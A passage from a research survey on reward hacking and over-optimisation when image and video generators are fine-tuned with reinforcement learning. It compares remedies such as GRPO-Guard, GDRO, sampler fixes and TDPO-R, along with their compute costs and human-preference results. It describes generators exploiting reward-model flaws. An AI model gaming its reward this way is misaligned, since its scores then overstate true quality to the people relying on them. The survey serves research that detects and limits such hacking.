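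GRPO-Guard needs no extra judgements from the reward model, so it takes much less compute than using a larger reward model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. They call scaling up the reward model, as RewardDance does, a natural next step.

### Removing faults from the sampler

A reward model can also score images inaccurately because the training sampler has left noise in them. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS) addresses the excess noise that Flow-GRPO's sampler leaves, which a reward model may score as fine texture. CPS keeps signal and noise in the right proportions at each step while still allowing random exploration.

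McAllister and colleagues describe a related fault, in which the network receives images whose noise level does not quite match the timestep it is given. Their sampler steps past the target time and then adds enough noise to return to it.

A larger reward model might be less easily misled by the leftover noise, but correcting the sampler removes that noise whatever the reward model's size. The survey reports more accurate rewards and more stable training with CPS, but not how much true quality improves. Simply using less noise during training could be counterproductive. The survey also cites a theoretical result that noisier training can improve the images a generator later makes without sampling noise.

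McAllister and colleagues identify another source of drift in the updates. Flow-GRPO reinforces the random changes that led to a good image, but only a small part of each change made the image better. Reinforcing the rest pushes the generator in arbitrary directions. Their algorithm makes two similar images and moves the generator along the difference between them, towards the one with the higher reward. A larger reward model would correct this drift only where it gave lower scores to images with the resulting faults.

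### Training on images made in advance

GDRO avoids generating new images during training. For each prompt, the original generator makes 16 images in advance and the reward function scores them. Training then uses an implicit reward, which measures how much better the fine-tuned network predicts the velocity for an image than the original network does:

s(x) = −β(‖v − v_θ‖² − ‖v − v₀‖²)

Here v is the correct velocity, and v_θ and v₀ are the two networks' predictions. The loss compares these implicit rewards with a target that gives image i a share proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ). With τ at 0.05, two images that score 1.0 and 0.9 have target shares of 88% and 12%. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce those shares, so training has a finite target for each pair of images. With a larger β, a smaller change to the network reaches that target.

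On FLUX.1-dev, GDRO reached a text score of 0.87 in 29.6 GPU hours, compared with 59.7 for Flow-GRPO. It reached 0.85 on GenEval in 68.4 GPU hours, compared with 250.3 for Flow-GRPO. These are training hours and may not include the time needed to generate the images in advance. GenEval required 800,000 images, 16 for each of 50,000 prompts.

The human evaluation is more direct evidence about hacking. Twenty-one people chose the best image in each of 20 sets from the text task.

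| Generator and its text score | Best match to prompt | Best quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev, 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO, 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained generators | 13.8% | 7.1% |

At the same text score, GDRO received about twice as many votes as Flow-GRPO on both questions. When asked about text accuracy, people called a tie 82.6% of the time. The rise from 0.87 to 0.95 therefore brought little visible improvement, while prompt agreement and quality got worse.

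Training on a fixed set of images limits the generator's search for exploits, but it also makes good images harder to discover. The untrained generator that Zhang and Liu studied almost never solved some position prompts, so a set of 16 images would rarely include a correct example for those prompts. *PRDP* compared training on fixed images with training on new ones, using HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards. Training on new images caught up with training on fixed images in about 10 epochs and then kept raising the reward.

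GDRO does not completely prevent reward hacking, and its score on the combined measure of reward and quality also fell at times during training. The tests used a text-recognition program and an object detector as rewards, so they do not show how well GDRO would work with a learned preference model.

### Changing the reward signal

Pref-GRPO bases an image's reward on the share of comparisons it wins, so an extremely saturated image gets no more reward than one that narrowly wins every comparison. But if the VLM that compares the images consistently picks the more saturated one, training still pushes the generator towards saturated images.

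Comparing every pair of images takes many more judgements than scoring each image separately. A group of 24 images has 276 pairs, and each comparison involves two images, so the VLM processes 552 images instead of 24, or 23 times as many. Moving from 8 to 26 billion parameters increases the computation per image only about threefold. With groups of eight, pairwise comparison processes seven times as many images. RewardDance avoids this growth by comparing each new image only with selected references.

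According to Liu and colleagues, SoliReward trains a video reward model on yes-or-no judgements of single clips, which should be less subjective than comparisons between two. It pairs accepted and rejected clips from different prompts so that the model learns general signs of quality. The method addresses label noise, which a larger network trained on the same labels could still learn. But pairing across prompts might introduce a bias. If clips of gymnasts are rejected more often than clips of landscapes, the reward model could learn to prefer landscapes. The survey gives no figures for SoliReward's effect on a generator.

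Other changes to the signal include ArtifactReward, which adds a check for malformed objects, and TaRoS, which adjusts the weights of several video scores during training.

### TDPO-R and what followed

In 2024, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* proposed TDPO-R, one of the first methods designed specifically to limit over-optimisation in image generators. It gives every denoising step its own reward. A small five-layer network, called the critic, estimates these rewards from the reward model's image features.

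The paper links over-optimisation to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit to its early training. In its experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the critic's active neurons seemed to carry this bias, while its inactive neurons worked against over-optimisation. TDPO-R therefore resets the active neurons at regular intervals. The paper tests TDPO-R with held-out reward models, which it calls a test of cross-reward generalisation.

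The test is now common, and GRPO-Guard's gold score is a version of it. The reset cannot be applied directly to GRPO, because GRPO has no critic. If primacy bias also affects the generator, GRPO would need a different remedy.

Newer methods have returned to step-level rewards, mostly to make training more effective. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image at each step and scores the improvement. Liu and colleagues report a PickScore of 23.1 for it, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO, but a higher training reward is not evidence of less hacking. Wang and colleagues also tested TempFlow-GRPO's way of weighting steps, which raised the reward faster but caused over-optimisation much earlier. That test did not include step-level rewards, but it shows that training each step more efficiently can make hacking worse.

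### What a larger reward model costs

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a reward model with 1 billion parameters take up about 2 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for 8 billion parameters and 52 GB for 26 billion. ReFL needs more memory because it also stores intermediate values to pass the gradient back through the reward model. GRPO uses only the reward model's scores, so the reward model can run on separate processors.

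Much of the remaining compute depends on the number of images. McAllister and colleagues score 864 images in each training epoch, for up to 1,000 epochs. The Flow-GRPO runs that *GDRO* used for comparison had a batch of 576 images per update. If every image was new, the published GPU hours work out at about 2.3 GPU-seconds per image for generation, scoring and training together. A reward model that took one GPU-second longer per image would increase the total by over 40%. For the 680-step GenEval run, this would add about 109 GPU hours to the original 250.

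These figures are estimates, not measurements of a large reward model. Wang and colleagues expect "substantial computational overhead" from scaling the reward model under GRPO, but do not measure it. A larger reward model adds computation only during training and does not slow the finished generator.

### Higher quality or only slower training?

A lower learning rate may only postpone over-optimisation, because the generator passes through the same states more slowly. Comparing runs at equal training reward distinguishes such a delay from a real improvement, which would give higher true quality at the same reward.

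Flow-GRPO's KL penalty passes this test on GenEval. GRPO-Guard also passes it on outside scores, and GDRO passes it on human judgements. On GenEval, the combined measure of reward and quality in *GDRO* began to fall after about 100 GPU hours under Flow-GRPO, and it reached a higher peak under GDRO. The evidence for DDRL, CPS and SoliReward is less specific. Early stopping does not change the trade-off, but a developer with a reliable outside measure can use it to keep the best checkpoint.

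RewardDance gives no quality curve, so its results can't be used for the same test of size. Li and colleagues saw a later levelling-off with a larger video judge, but this could simply mean that over-optimisation came later.

The same study comes close to testing judge size in combination with another remedy, TaRoS. But it doesn't include a run with the smaller judge and without TaRoS, so it can't show whether TaRoS increases or reduces the benefit of a larger judge.

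A complete test would train the same generator with a small and a large reward model, each with the old clipping and with GRPO-Guard, and track human ratings past their peak in all four runs. GRPO-Guard should help with either reward model because it corrects a fault in the algorithm. A KL penalty would probably help less with the larger reward model if that model makes fewer errors, because the penalty would then restrain more changes that people want.
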